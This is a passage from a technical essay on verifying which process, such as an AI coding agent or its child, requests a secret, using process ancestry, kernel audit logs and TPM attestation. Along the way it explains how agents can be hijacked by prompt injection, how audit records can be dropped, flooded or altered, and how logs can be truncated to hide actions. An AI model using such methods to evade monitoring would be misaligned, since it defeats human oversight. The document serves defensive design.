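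In *Launch constraints disappear*, a thread on Apple's developer forums, a developer reports that an app lost its launch constraints when the development tools re-signed it for distribution. An Apple engineer replies that the tools are meant to preserve them. Publishers should check that the finished app still has its constraints, because an app without them still has a valid signature and runs normally.

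The responsible process can also differ from what a developer expects. *XPC Service Installed Outside App Doesn't Set Responsible* describes a developer who set a constraint so that a separately installed service would run only on behalf of one app. On macOS 15.7.1, the system treated the service as its own responsible process, so the constraint blocked every launch.

### Windows managed installer

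Managed installer is an option in App Control for Business that uses file tags to pass on permission to run. An administrator designates a program that installs software for the organisation as a managed installer. When that program runs, Windows monitors its process and any child processes and tags the files they write, according to Microsoft's *Automatically allow apps deployed by a managed installer*. If the policy trusts managed installers, Windows then allows a tagged program to run because of its origin, unless a rule denies it.

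The tag is in the file's extended attributes, which are extra fields that the file system stores with the file. Microsoft's *Managed installer and ISG technical reference and troubleshooting guide* explains how an administrator can read the tag to check whether a managed installer created the file. According to Microsoft, Windows applies explicit deny rules first, then explicit allow rules, and considers the tag only if neither matches.

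Microsoft calls the method a heuristic and says that it doesn't give the same security guarantees as explicit rules. It lists several ways in which the tag can be misleading or absent:

- Administrators, or malware with their rights, may be able to get around the policy. If the installer runs with an ordinary user's rights, that user's malware may be able to do so too.
- Some installers launch the application when they finish. Tracking then extends to every file that the application creates during that first run, including programs nobody meant to approve.
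- An application that updates itself writes the new files without the tag, so the new version may not run.

The second limitation would be serious for an agent. If a managed installer started coder at the end of an installation, Windows could approve programs that coder wrote during that session. Microsoft advises administrators to choose an installation method that limits running applications as part of installation. Even an accurate tag shows only where a program came from, so the broker could not use it to identify the process that started the program.

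### Compiler rules in Santa

Santa is an open-source tool that decides which programs may run on a Mac. Such tools have trouble with programs under development because every build has a new hash. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* describes Santa's solution, a compiler rule. When an approved compiler writes a program, Santa creates a transitive rule that allows the program for six months on that machine only.

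North Pole Security's *The Complete Guide to CEL in Santa Rules* explains that the new rule for a compiler's output is an ordinary local rule. The rule lets the built program run but doesn't make that program a compiler, so programs it writes get no rule. Managed installer has no comparable limit because it also tracks the installer's child processes.

The compiler rule has to cover the last program that writes the file, which may be a signing tool rather than the compiler. North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* warns that a compiler rule for codesign, Apple's signing tool, could allow any program to be re-signed and executed. Anyone able to use codesign could then get a program allowed, including coder on the example laptop. North Pole Security's remedy is to treat codesign as a compiler only when a known build tool is among its ancestors. A similar condition on the compiler's arguments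 excludes runs that produce no program.

Santa can also apply ancestry rules to agents, but this requires Workshop, North Pole Security's management product. One of its examples blocks the download tool curl when any of its ancestors is a coding agent. Since version 2026.9, a rule can also attach an annotation to a process and specify whether descendants inherit it. The annotation can include the process number and its version, so two runs of coder would get different annotations. This works like the broker's walk in reverse, because Santa records the result at the start and passes it down to descendants. North Pole Security acknowledges that ancestor rules don't fully guard against background services that detach.

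### SELinux domain transitions

SELinux is a security module in the Linux kernel that gives each process a label called a domain, and each file a label called a type. The policy lists what each domain may do. A new process starts in its creator's domain, but the domain can change when the process loads a program. Suppose that planner runs in planner_d, coder's program file has the type coder_exec, and coder should run in coder_d. The transition needs three permissions:

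1. planner_d may execute files of type coder_exec.
2. Files of type coder_exec may serve as an entry point to coder_d.
3. A process in planner_d may move to coder_d.

If planner executes another file, the second condition fails and the process can't enter coder_d. If a process in a different domain executes coder, the third condition fails unless the policy also permits that transition. The label therefore reflects both the process's descent and the program it executed. The kernel keeps the label with the process and can report it to the broker when the two communicate over a Unix domain socket, but the report describes the connection, not each message.

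SELinux can also limit a child to its parent's permissions. If a policy author declares coder_d to be bounded by planner_d, the kernel denies coder_d any permission that planner_d lacks. Without that declaration, a transition can increase authority as well as reduce it, because system services often need programs that do things their callers can't.

The label identifies a file's type, not its contents. Anyone who can write to a file of type coder_exec, or give another file that type, can run different code in coder_d, so SELinux needs a separate check of the hash or signature. In permissive mode, SELinux records violations without blocking them. Many Linux desktops don't use SELinux, and those that do often run the user's programs in a single, largely unrestricted domain. On those desktops, planner and coder would share a label unless somebody wrote a policy for them.

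The table compares the four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What passes to the child or file | Where the system keeps it | Does it narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch constraints | Permission to run | Conditions in the child's signature | No |
| Managed installer | Permission to run | The file's extended attributes | No |
| Santa compiler rule | Permission to run | A local rule, for six months | Yes, the output is not a compiler |
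| SELinux transition | A domain with its permissions | The process's label in the kernel | If the policy is written that way |

### A shell in the middle

Programs often start others through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If planner starts a shell and the shell creates coder, the shell is coder's parent, and a constraint that requires planner as the parent blocks the launch. But some shells load a single command in their own process instead of creating a new one. Planner is then coder's parent, and the constraint allows the launch. The same command can therefore pass or fail depending on the shell. The broker's walk finds the shell in both cases because it includes program loads.

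Adding the shell to the list of acceptable parents would remove most of the protection, because every user can run the shell and its signature doesn't cover the commands it receives. Requiring planner somewhere among the ancestors is better, but that rule also accepts a copy of coder started by an unexpected program that descends from planner. The simplest fix is for planner to start coder directly.

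### An update to coder or planner

If the rule for coder pins its hash, each update to coder needs a new entry, and both versions may be running during the changeover. The broker has to either accept both hashes until the last old process exits or cut off sessions still in progress.

Planner and coder can't pin each other's exact hashes in their signatures. Coder's cdhash covers its launch constraints, so coder's hash would depend on planner's, and planner's would depend on coder's. The publisher would need to know each hash before computing the other. At least one of the two checks has to use a name and team identifier, or a list kept outside both programs. The broker's policy is a natural place for that list if neither program can edit it.

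### The right program with the wrong input

A signature on coder doesn't cover its arguments, environment variables or inherited files. Any of these might select a different configuration file, turn on a debugging interface or redirect the agent to another model server. In Kendall-Kuppe's demonstration, the helper was correctly signed throughout, and one argument caused the harm.

A parent constraint stops programs other than planner from supplying that argument, but it doesn't help if planner passes on text from an untrusted source. Santa can inspect arguments and environment variables before a launch, and North Pole Security's examples block a variable that makes macOS load an extra library into a program. Similarly, on an SELinux domain transition, the kernel by default signals the system's program loader to ignore variables that could change which libraries the program loads.

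A list of forbidden settings can fail because a new release of coder may add a dangerous option that isn't on the list. Planner can instead build the arguments and environment from a short approved list and inherit nothing else. In the induction, the requirement on *c* then covers both the program and how it was started.

### A parent that starts whatever it is told to

Coder runs programs on instructions from its user, its language model or a project's files, so an attacker who influences those instructions can have coder start an approved program for the wrong purpose. Security researchers call a program in coder's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. The kernel's facts are all correct and coder's signature is valid, but *G* wrongly treats coder's choice of child as evidence that the child should receive a secret.

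Codesign, the managed installer and the shell have the same weakness, because they start or approve anything on request. Such a program should pass on no more authority than the policy's author would give to anyone who can make a request. Anyone who writes text that coder reads can make a request of it, so *G* should usually exclude the deployment key.

Longer chains add another reason to narrow. Suppose each of five links has an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of resting on a wrong judgement. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Narrowing limits what a mistake far down the chain can expose, though it doesn't reduce the chance of one. In Ganesan's design, too, permissions can only shrink when one agent delegates to another.

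Some children need a secret that their parent must not have. For example, a deployment tool below coder might need the deployment key. Passing the key down the chain would mean trusting coder with it. Instead, the policy can give the tool its own permission, based on its code and on a person's approval of the particular deployment. The tool must then treat everything it receives from coder as untrusted input.

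### Blocking a launch or detecting it later

Launch constraints and SELinux transitions act before the program runs, so they stop a forbidden child before it can do harm, but a mistaken rule also stops legitimate work. An administrator can set Santa to allow programs that no rule covers (monitor mode), block them (lockdown mode), or ask the user (standalone mode). North Pole Security also suggests that a new rule at first only mark the launches it would have blocked. The administrator reviews these matches and turns on blocking once they all appear to be genuine problems.

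Rules about ancestors or arguments also take more processing than rules about the program alone. Santa can reuse a decision about a file, but it must evaluate an ancestor rule at every launch. North Pole Security warns that this can slow programs that start very often.

Waite (2026), in *WWDC26*, reports that macOS 27 lets administrators of managed Macs specify which programs may run, including command-line tools, and blocks all others. Such a list would stop unknown programs from running on the laptop, but it would still allow the approved coder to start the approved interpreter.

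Detection is useful for conditions that nobody can test at launch, such as a program that coder loads an hour later or a request that coder makes after reading hostile text. It can come too late, because a short-lived child may finish before anyone examines the record. This matters less for the deployment key, since the broker can complete its walk before it answers. But a child doesn't have to ask the broker before it deletes files or copies data to a server, so those actions have to be blocked at launch or when the child attempts them.

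## Kernel event records and what can be missing from them

When the broker traces a sender back to planner, it often has to go through processes that have already exited. It therefore needs kernel event records, and its result depends on premise 4, that those records are complete and unaltered. Listing the running processes at intervals is not an adequate substitute because, as Cui and colleagues point out, a compromised agent can run a temporary script and finish within milliseconds, before the next listing.

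### What the record of a program start contains

Linux audit, part of the kernel, records the system calls selected by an administrator's rules. A background program called auditd writes the records to disk. Starting a program produces several records with the same serial number. Together they contain the system call and its result, the process IDs of the program and its parent, the program's path, and its arguments. They also include a session number and a login identifier, which stays the same if the person switches to another account after logging in. They don't normally include the program's hash or signer.

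Monitors based on eBPF pass what they observe in the kernel to a collector in user mode. Tetragon, one such monitor, gives each process an identifier built from the machine's name, the process number and a time, and includes the parent's identifier in the record. Falco compares events with a list of rules and reports only the matches, so a program start that matches no rule does not appear in its output. Microsoft has moved its security product for Linux to eBPF and, since version 101.2408.0000, no longer supports auditd as a supplementary source for it. Microsoft says eBPF reduces overhead and eliminates conflicts between applications over system-wide audit rules.

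On macOS, Endpoint Security's record of a program load includes the new program's audit token, cdhash, signing identifier and team identifier, as well as the audit tokens of the parent and the responsible process. If launchd has adopted the process, the record still contains the original parent's process ID. This record gives the broker more of the information it needs than any other source here.

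Windows can write event 4688 to its security log whenever a process starts. The event includes the account and the process IDs and paths of the new process and its creator, but it includes the command line only if an administrator has turned on a separate setting. Sysmon's event 1 adds file hashes and the GUIDs of the process and its parent. Neither event includes the program's signer. Sysmon also records the parent that Windows lists, which can differ from the process that made the call to create the new one.

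| Source | Identifier of the process | Parent | Code identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | Process number and event time | Current parent's number | Path |
| Tetragon | Identifier that includes a time | Parent's identifier | Path, by default |
| Endpoint Security | Audit token | Tokens of the parent and the responsible process | cdhash, signing identifier and team identifier |
| Windows event 4688 | Process number | Creator's number and path | Path |
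| Sysmon event 1 | Process GUID | GUID of the listed parent | Path and hashes |

### Rebuilding the chain from six records

Suppose coder has exited and the Python interpreter, process 4230, now requests a secret from the broker. The log contains these six invented records, and each record of a program load also includes the program's hash.

| Record | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00.000 | 4100 loads planner |
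| 2 | 10:02:10.100 | 4100 creates 4212 |
| 3 | 10:02:10.104 | 4212 loads coder |
| 4 | 10:05:31.200 | 4212 creates 4230 |
| 5 | 10:05:31.203 | 4230 loads Python |
| 6 | 10:05:32.750 | 4212 exits |

The broker starts from process 4230, which loaded Python according to record 5. Record 4 shows that process 4212 created it, and records 3 and 6 show that 4212 was running coder at the time. Records 2 and 1 trace the ancestry back to planner. The policy lets coder pass Python only the token for reading source code, so the broker releases that token and refuses the deployment key.

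The next table shows what happens if one record is missing and the broker takes the other five at face value.

| Missing record | What the log then implies | What the broker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner's program is unknown | Asks the kernel, since planner is still running |
| 2 | Nobody knows who created 4212 | Refuses |
| 3 | 4212 was an unchanged copy of planner | Refuses, unless planner may start Python |
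| 4 | Nobody knows who created 4230 | Refuses |
| 5 | 4230 is an unchanged copy of coder | Releases all three secrets |
| 6 | Coder is still running | May mistake a later process 4212 for coder |

Record 5 is the most dangerous one to lose. Without it, the interpreter looks like an unchanged copy of coder, so the policy gives it everything coder could have, including the deployment key.

Record 4 is evidence that coder created the interpreter, and without it the broker can't establish descent. But the broker infers that 4230 still runs coder from the absence of any record of a later load, and that inference is sound only if the log is complete.

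The broker can avoid much of this dependence. It should query the kernel for the program a running process is executing instead of inferring it from the log. For a process that has exited, it can require a record of a program load with an approved hash and otherwise treat the process as unknown. This rule would reject some legitimate child processes that never load a program of their own.

The broker also needs to detect missing records. Endpoint Security numbers the messages it sends to each client, so a jump in the numbers means it dropped at least one message. Linux audit counts the records it has lost. The broker can't determine from either number what the missing records described, so if a loss occurred between planner's start and the request, the safe response is to refuse the request or ask the developer.

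### Full buffers

The kernel puts each record into a buffer in memory, and the collector moves it from there to storage. Suppose programs produce *r* records a second, the collector handles *c* a second, and the buffer holds *B* records. If *r* is greater than *c*, an empty buffer fills in *B*/(*r* − *c*) seconds. Once the buffer is full, the monitor has to discard records or make programs wait.

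*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) provides figures for estimating how quickly a buffer can fill. Records from sysdig, a widely used Linux monitoring tool, average 175 bytes, so a 16 MB buffer holds about 96,000 of them. Sysdig processes roughly a million records a second. If programs produced 1.5 million a second, the buffer would fill in about a fifth of a second. If the load continued, a larger buffer would only delay the loss of records.

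Sekar and colleagues tested four existing tools with two simple programs, one that imitates a mail server's use of files and one that repeatedly runs the echo command. They chose these programs because they knew how many system calls each would make, so they could count the missing ones. With the mail-server program at full speed, the research tool CamFlow lost about 66% of the events counted, and ProvBPF, another research tool, lost about 98%. Sysdig recorded everything only after the researchers slowed the programs to about a third of normal speed. Auditd lost nothing, but it made the echo program about five times slower and the mail-server program eight times slower.

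On a 12-core machine running 12 copies of each program, sysdig lost more than 95% of events in the worst case. Tetragon and another eBPF tool, Tracee, lost about 90% in the mail-server test. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of these two tools may not have intended them to record every system call. The broker needs only process creations, program loads and exits, whereas most system calls read, write, open or close files. A monitor that discards the other calls inside the kernel, before they reach the buffer, has far less to process, but a program that starts thousands of others can still overload it.

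### How eAudit avoids losses

Sekar and colleagues' own tool, eAudit, uses eBPF and runs on an unmodified kernel. Its records average 17 bytes, a tenth of sysdig's, because it encodes the type of event in one byte and leaves out whatever a reader can infer. It also reduces how often it performs the slow parts of the work. Each processor core collects *p* records in a small cache before moving them to the shared buffer, and eAudit wakes the collector only after *w* such batches. Apart from the work of gathering the record itself, the cost per record is

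*t*_q/*p* + *t*_s/(*w*·*p*),

where *t*_q is the time to put a batch in the shared buffer and *t*_s is the time to wake the collector. On the 12-core machine these are about 0.8 and 2.9 microseconds. With *p* = *w* = 1, every record costs 3.7 microseconds, which limits the tool to about 270,000 records a second. With eAudit's default values, *p* = 100 and *w* = 8, the cost is about 0.01 microseconds.

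Larger batches also mean that more records wait in memory, where an intruder might reach them. With *N* cores, up to (*N* + *w*)·*p* records can be waiting, which is (12 + 8) × 100 = 2,000 here. Sekar and colleagues choose *w* to minimise the product of the cost and this number, which gives

*w* = √(*N*·*t*_s/*t*_q) = √(12 × 2.9/0.8) ≈ 6.6.

The product hardly changes between 5 and 10, so they use 8 on every machine.

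eAudit lost no records in any test, including one that made about 17 million system calls a second. On average the test programs took 18% longer to run, or 5.8% longer without the three programs designed to make as many system calls as possible. The researchers caution that machines with many more than twelve cores may need further changes, such as several shared buffers.

### One process that floods the log

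A program without special privileges can make another program's records disappear by rapidly generating a very large number of events. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls such a process a super producer. Most monitors have one collector for the whole machine, so the super producer's events displace other processes' records. On the laptop, a compromised package running under the developer's account could hide a program load this way.

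Jiang and colleagues tested the effect on a server with two web applications. Heavy traffic to one application created the flood. The researchers then broke into the other and checked whether the monitor had recorded anything about the intruder's control connection. They made 120 attempts for each monitor under each of two arrangements. This table gives the number of attempts in which the monitor recorded nothing about the connection:

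| Monitor | Default settings | Applications in separate cgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 120 | 115 |
| LTTng | 107 | 107 |
| Linux audit | 120 | 120 |
| NoDrop | 0 | 0 |

Separate cgroups made little difference because the applications still shared a collector and the flood stayed within the first application's limit on processor time.

One fix is to give the collector all the processor time it needs, but then the flood slows everything else on the machine. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, monitors of this kind slowed other applications by as much as 59.1% on average. Their design, NoDrop, gives each thread (a separate sequence of execution within a process) its own buffer. When the buffer is full, the thread has to stop and process its records using its own share of processor time, so a flood mainly slows the process that causes it. NoDrop slowed three popular applications by an average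 of 4.0%, regardless of how many events the super producer generated.

NoDrop runs the code that handles the records inside the monitored process. Jiang and colleagues protect this code with a random location, separate memory and a processor feature that blocks access to it while the ordinary program runs. They also scan the program for instructions that could turn that feature off. This scan is harder to apply to an agent whose JavaScript runtime generates machine code as it runs.

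Sekar and colleagues found that Linux audit lost no records, while Jiang and colleagues found that it dropped nearly everything once the super producer reached 1% of its highest rate. Differences in load and settings probably explain the disagreement. Sekar and colleagues ran one single-threaded program and tuned each tool, whereas Jiang and colleagues ran one producer per core. Linux audit also has a setting for how long a program waits when the queue is full before the kernel drops the record. Neither paper reports a direct comparison, so an administrator who depends on auditd should test it with the machine's actual settings and workload.

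### Arguments that change and calls that nobody monitors

A record can also be wrong even when no buffer overflows. When a process asks to load a program, the path and arguments are in its own memory. A monitor attached to the start of the system call reads them there before the kernel makes its own copy. If another thread changes them between the two reads, the kernel runs a different command from the one logged. Vulners' *kernel: Race condition vulnerability in execve argv arguments* describes a flaw of this kind in Linux audit that let an attacker misrepresent commands or evade logging. The kernel's developers have since fixed it.

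The general remedy is to record the kernel's copy. A monitor can do this from the Linux Security Modules hooks, which the kernel calls while deciding whether to allow an operation. eAudit, built by Sekar and colleagues, attaches to the start and end of system calls instead, because some distributions, including Ubuntu, did not enable those hooks for eBPF without a rebuilt kernel. Its records of arguments are therefore open to this kind of change. It also stores at most 32 arguments and environment variables for each program start. A developer's environment can easily contain more than that, so a variable that redirects coder to a different model server might not appear in the log.

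A monitor may also miss events when a program can make the same kind of request through more than one kernel interface. Linux has two calls that load a program, execve and execveat, and audit rules that cover only execve will miss programs loaded through execveat. Linux's io_uring interface lets a program queue file and network operations in memory it shares with the kernel, without a separate system call for each. Monitors that record only the usual read, write and connect calls miss these operations. A monitor can record them at the point where the kernel performs the operation, whichever interface the request came through, or planner can block coder from using io_uring.

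Finally, a log doesn't include events from before the monitor started. The monitor has to begin with a list of the processes already running, and the broker has to treat their earlier history as unknown. The simplest fix is to start the monitor before planner.

### Records changed before they reach storage

Sending records to another machine protects them only after they leave. An intruder who has gained high privileges can remove the records of the break-in while they are still in memory, before the secure log receives them. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella et al., 2020) showed this, contradicting the assumption in earlier secure log designs that an event's record was protected as soon as the event happened.

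Sekar and colleagues measured how many records are exposed in this way. They stopped a test program at a random moment and counted the records that reached the log afterwards, which averaged about 79,000 to 88,000 for auditd, 52,000 to 70,000 for sysdig and 280,000 to 435,000 for CamFlow. They estimate that these records cover up to about a second of activity, long enough for an automated attack to erase the evidence of its entry.

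For eAudit, which the researchers measured from inside the tool, the average was 426 records when the test programs used one core and 1,007 when they used twelve. eAudit also sends the most important records sooner. It sends the record of a program load or a change of user to the collector at once, while up to eight records of process creation can accumulate. No record waits in a core's cache for longer than about 16 milliseconds. As a result, fewer than ten records of important calls were usually waiting. Sekar and colleagues examined recorded attacks from a DARPA research programme and concluded that the attacks needed more important calls than that, though they don't claim that an attack using so few is impossible.

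Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022), in *HARDLOG*, put the log on a separate audit device. They explain that securing each record as soon as the kernel produces it slows a machine too much, so existing systems protect records in batches, sometimes after tens of seconds. HardLog makes the program wait until the device has stored the record of a critical call, such as a program load, and stores other records within a short, fixed delay. This leaves no interval in which to alter the critical records, but it requires special hardware and a modified kernel. eAudit needs neither, but it leaves a small interval in which records can be altered. Its prototype also writes to a local file, so its records are safe from an administrator only if a protected remote store is added.

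### Hash chains and keys that change

If an intruder can reach the stored log, the verifier needs a way to detect changes. The usual method is a hash chain. Let *m*ᵢ be the *i*th record and *h*₀ a fixed starting value. The logger computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Each hash depends on every earlier record. If someone changes record 5 in the example so that process 4230 appears to have loaded coder, *h*₅ changes, and so does *h*₆. A verifier with a trustworthy copy of *h*₆ will detect the change. Without such a copy the chain offers little protection, because anyone who can rewrite the file can also recompute all the hashes.

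A secret key prevents the recomputation. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with the key can produce. But if the logger keeps one key in memory, an intruder can take it and produce valid tags for altered records. The logger therefore replaces the key after every record:

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ)

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ)

The logger stores the tag *t*ᵢ with the record and erases the key *k*ᵢ. Each key is the hash H of the previous one, so the verifier can compute them all from the first key, which it keeps somewhere else. An intruder who arrives when the current key is *k*₅₀₁ can compute *k*₅₀₂ but can't reverse H to recover *k*₅₀₀, so they can't change the first 500 records without detection.

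This protects a record only once it has its tag, so KennyLoggings, the defence that Paccagnella and colleagues proposed against their own attack, creates the tag inside the kernel as part of recording the event. *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022) states that the 2020 attack broke every other secure logging system, and presents an improved version of KennyLoggings. Both designs detect tampering but do not prevent it. If an intruder deletes the record of a program load, the broker knows that the log is unreliable but still doesn't know which program the process loaded.

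The tags also do not prove that the records are true. An intruder who controls the logger at record 501 can write false records from then on with valid tags, and a compromised kernel can supply false records from the beginning. A verifier can't use the tags to detect an event that the monitor dropped because its buffer was full, since no record of it entered the chain. The logger can at least add an entry whenever it detects a loss, so the verifier knows which part of the history it can't use.

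### The missing end of a log

If the intruder who arrived at record 501 deletes records 401 to 500 and writes nothing more, the remaining 400 records all have valid tags. The verifier can't tell this log from the log of a machine that stopped after record 400, because the remaining records contain no information about how many should follow.

Detecting the deletion requires a witness outside the intruder's control. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source tool for logging AI agents, explains that the witness needs to store only two numbers at intervals, the count of records and the latest hash. If the witness has stored 500 and *h*₅₀₀, a log that ends at record 400 fails the check. The check also fails if the log's owner has deleted an embarrassing day's records and recomputed the chain.

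The witness protects only the records covered by the laptop's last report. If the laptop writes 200 process records a minute and reports every five minutes, an intruder can remove up to 1,000 recent records without contradicting that report. More frequent reports reduce this number. The witness can also treat a missed report as a warning, though a laptop that is asleep or offline will miss reports too.

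The witness has to be independent of the party that might cheat. According to Help Net Security, a witness run by the log's owner can convince the owner, but not a customer, that the log is intact. On the example laptop, the broker's separate account could hold the two numbers, which would be enough to guard against tampering by other code in the developer's account. An administrator could change both copies, so guarding against administrators requires a witness on another machine. Custos, a design from 2020, uses the other machines in a company's network as witnesses. They check one another's logs and can detect tampering in nearly real time, while secure hardware protects the signing keys.

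### A log outside the agent's sandbox

Most of the designs above treat all programs on a machine alike. In 2026, developers applied the same techniques to agents, where a trusted parent process can keep the log.

The open-source tool nono runs an agent in a sandbox and writes the log from a process outside it, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's page for a conference talk (OpenSSF, 2026). nono uses Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process irreversibly restrict its own access to files and other resources. The agent therefore can't reach the log, even if a prompt injection causes it to try. nono also keeps real credentials out of the agent's environment, so the agent can't copy them.

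An example in Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation shows how to check such a log. The agent may query a log service, but the policy blocks changed arguments, deletions and requests to another part of the service. At the end, the script checks the chain of events, the root of a Merkle tree and a separate audit ledger. It then checks the signature against a pinned public key, which the verifier already has. If the verifier instead accepted whatever key came with the log, it would not detect that an intruder had replaced the whole log and signed the new one with a different key.

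If planner ran coder in nono's sandbox, coder couldn't edit the record of its own actions. Other programs in the developer's account would be outside the sandbox, however, so the log would still need its own user account, as the broker has. The design protects the log's contents, but the log would lack any action that nono doesn't record.

### A log of what the agent declares

Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own computers. PunkGo, which implements this idea, has a component that Zhang calls a kernel, though it is an ordinary user-mode program and not part of the operating system's kernel. Agents submit their actions to this program, which checks them against the agents' permissions and logs them.

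The log is a Merkle tree in the format of Certificate Transparency, the public logs in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue for websites. The tree lets PunkGo prove that a record is in the log without sharing the whole log. For 10,000 records, the proof needs 14 32-byte hashes (448 bytes). The tree also supports a proof that a newer log begins with all the records of an older one. PunkGo took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to process a typical action and could handle about 400 a second, which is ample for one person's agents.

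In one test, Zhang changed the third of five records directly in the database, and the check against the original root failed, as intended. In another, agents submitted 20 actions, five of them outside their permissions. PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted actions and rejected the others without recording them. Zhang acknowledges that security logs usually include failed attempts, and suggests an optional extension to record them. The omission would be a serious problem for a master process, because repeated attempts to reach forbidden files may be the earliest sign that somebody has hijacked an agent.

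PunkGo's larger limitation is that it does not run or observe programs. An agent runs a command itself and then reports the result, with hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the report has the right format, but not that the command ran or that the hashes correspond to real data. Zhang acknowledges this and compares PunkGo to a Certificate Transparency log, which records that an authority claims to have issued a certificate. The proof of completeness therefore covers only permitted actions that an agent submits and has the budget for. These are far fewer than all the actions on the computer, and PunkGo has no record of anything an agent does without reporting it.

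Zhang also excludes an administrator who stops the program and rebuilds the tree. Detecting the rebuild would require an outside party to keep copies of the root. PunkGo can export signed roots for this purpose, but it doesn't yet publish them.

Zhang proposes comparing the agent's reports with system calls recorded through eBPF, but considers matching them a separate research problem because one reported action can involve thousands of calls. The broker could start by checking only program loads. If coder reports that it ran Python, the kernel's log should show that coder or one of its children loaded a program at about that time. If no load appears, either the report is false or the record was lost. The log may also show a load that coder didn't report, which means something in its process tree ran an undeclared program.

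## Whether the kernel itself can be trusted

The broker gets information from the kernel about which process sent a request, what started that process and which program it is running. If an attacker has changed the kernel, all of this information may be false, and hash chains only preserve the false records. The kernel also controls the broker's memory, so the attacker can read the deployment key there without making a request.

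Evidence for premise 5 therefore has to come from something the kernel can't alter, and another machine has to check it. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable attestation is hopeless without hardware support, because a compromised operating system could send a remote verifier the same evidence as an intact one.

### Secure boot and measured boot

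A computer first runs its firmware, which is software built into the machine. The firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel. Anyone who replaces one of them also controls everything that starts after it.

With secure boot, the firmware runs the bootloader only if its signature is valid, and the bootloader then checks the kernel in the same way. With measured boot, each stage hashes the next and records the hash in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) before handing over control. A TPM is a small security component with its own keys and registers, and it may be a separate chip or part of the processor.

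Secure boot can stop an unsigned kernel, but it doesn't give a remote verifier any evidence that it did so. It may also accept an old bootloader that has a known flaw and a valid signature. Measured boot doesn't stop anything, but a verifier can find out afterwards what ran. Many computers use both. The test machine that Thomas and colleagues built, which ran Fedora Linux, made these measurements as it started:

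| Measured by | Register | What it hashed |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4 | Shim, a small first bootloader signed by Microsoft |
| Firmware | 7 | The secure boot settings |
| Shim | 4 | GRUB, the main Linux bootloader |
| GRUB | 8 | The arguments for the next stage |
| GRUB | 9 | The initial file system and the kernel |
| Startup script | 11 | The service manager systemd and the SELinux and IMA policies |

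The verifier has to trust the firmware because the firmware takes the first measurement. The threat model therefore excludes attackers who can modify the firmware or the hardware.

### Replaying a log by hand

Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these boot registers, known as Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). It can only extend the register:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

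The TPM appends the new measurement to the register's old value, hashes the result and stores the hash in the register. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

Register 4 in the table receives two measurements, so its log has two entries. We can do the arithmetic by hand if we replace SHA-256 with a toy hash that joins two two-digit numbers and takes the remainder after division by 97. Suppose shim's hash is 41, GRUB's is 73 and the register starts at 00.

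| Log entry | Joined number | New register value |
|---|---|---|
| Shim, 41 | 0041 | 41 |
| GRUB, 73 | 4173 | 02 |

A verifier who has the log repeats the calculation and gets 02. If an attacker's bootloader with the hash 58 had run instead of shim, the joined number in the second step would be 5873 and the register would hold 53. The attacker could edit the log to show 41, but the verifier would then calculate 02 while the TPM's register still held 53. The result also depends on the order of the hashes, since 73 followed by 41 gives 66.

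The toy hash is too weak for real use. An attacker whose register holds 53 could extend it with 37, and the edited log would pass because 5337 leaves a remainder of 2. With SHA-256, finding such a value is infeasible in practice.

### A quote with a fresh nonce

The verifier can't read the registers itself, so it asks the TPM for a quote, which is a signed statement of their values:

quote = Sign(*sk*, PCR values ‖ nonce)

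1. The verifier sends the laptop a new nonce.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with a key that never leaves it unencrypted.
3. The laptop sends back the quote and the log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, replays the log, and compares each entry with the hashes it approves.

Software on the laptop handles the log and could edit it, but then the replay would fail. It could also send a quote from before an attack, but that quote would have the wrong nonce. The verifier must know beforehand that the public key belongs to a genuine TPM. Otherwise, a program could generate its own key and sign invented values.

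Thomas and colleagues also have the TPM use the signing key only when registers 4, 7, 8, 9 and 11 hold the expected values. When they changed each measured item in turn and restarted the machine, it lost access to the key every time.

Even when the machine has started correctly, the TPM must also reject signing requests from other programs. Linux has no standard way to tell the TPM which program sent a command, so the researchers restrict access to a secret that must accompany each request. An attacker who compromises the kernel even briefly could copy the secret and use it later. The researchers recommend replacing this method with a change to Linux that lets the TPM distinguish between programs.

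### From boot to programs with IMA and Keylime

IMA continues the chain after the kernel starts. It can extend a TPM register with each program hash it adds to its log, so a verifier can replay this log the way it replays the boot log.

Keylime is an open-source system that does this. Its agent, an ordinary background service rather than an AI agent, collects the quote and both logs. A registrar checks that the signing key belongs to the machine's TPM. The verifier then repeatedly requests evidence and can send revocation messages to other machines if a check fails.

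Keylime's documentation warns that checking registers against fixed values is fragile, because an update to the firmware, bootloader or kernel changes what the registers hold. It recommends checking boot log entries against rules instead. For programs, the verifier can compare hashes with an approved list or check signatures.

In an example from Red Hat's *Deploying Keylime for runtime monitoring*, the verifier found 781 acceptable entries and one script that was not on the approved list, so it marked the machine as failed and stopped requesting evidence. The last successful check had been only two seconds earlier, but the script could already have done its work.

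Keylime can also release a secret only if a machine passes its checks, as the broker needs to do. According to Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring*, it sends an encrypted file and decrypts it only if the machine satisfies the TPM policy and the list of approved programs. If the TPM is virtual, however, the result depends on the integrity of the host machine, according to Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime*.

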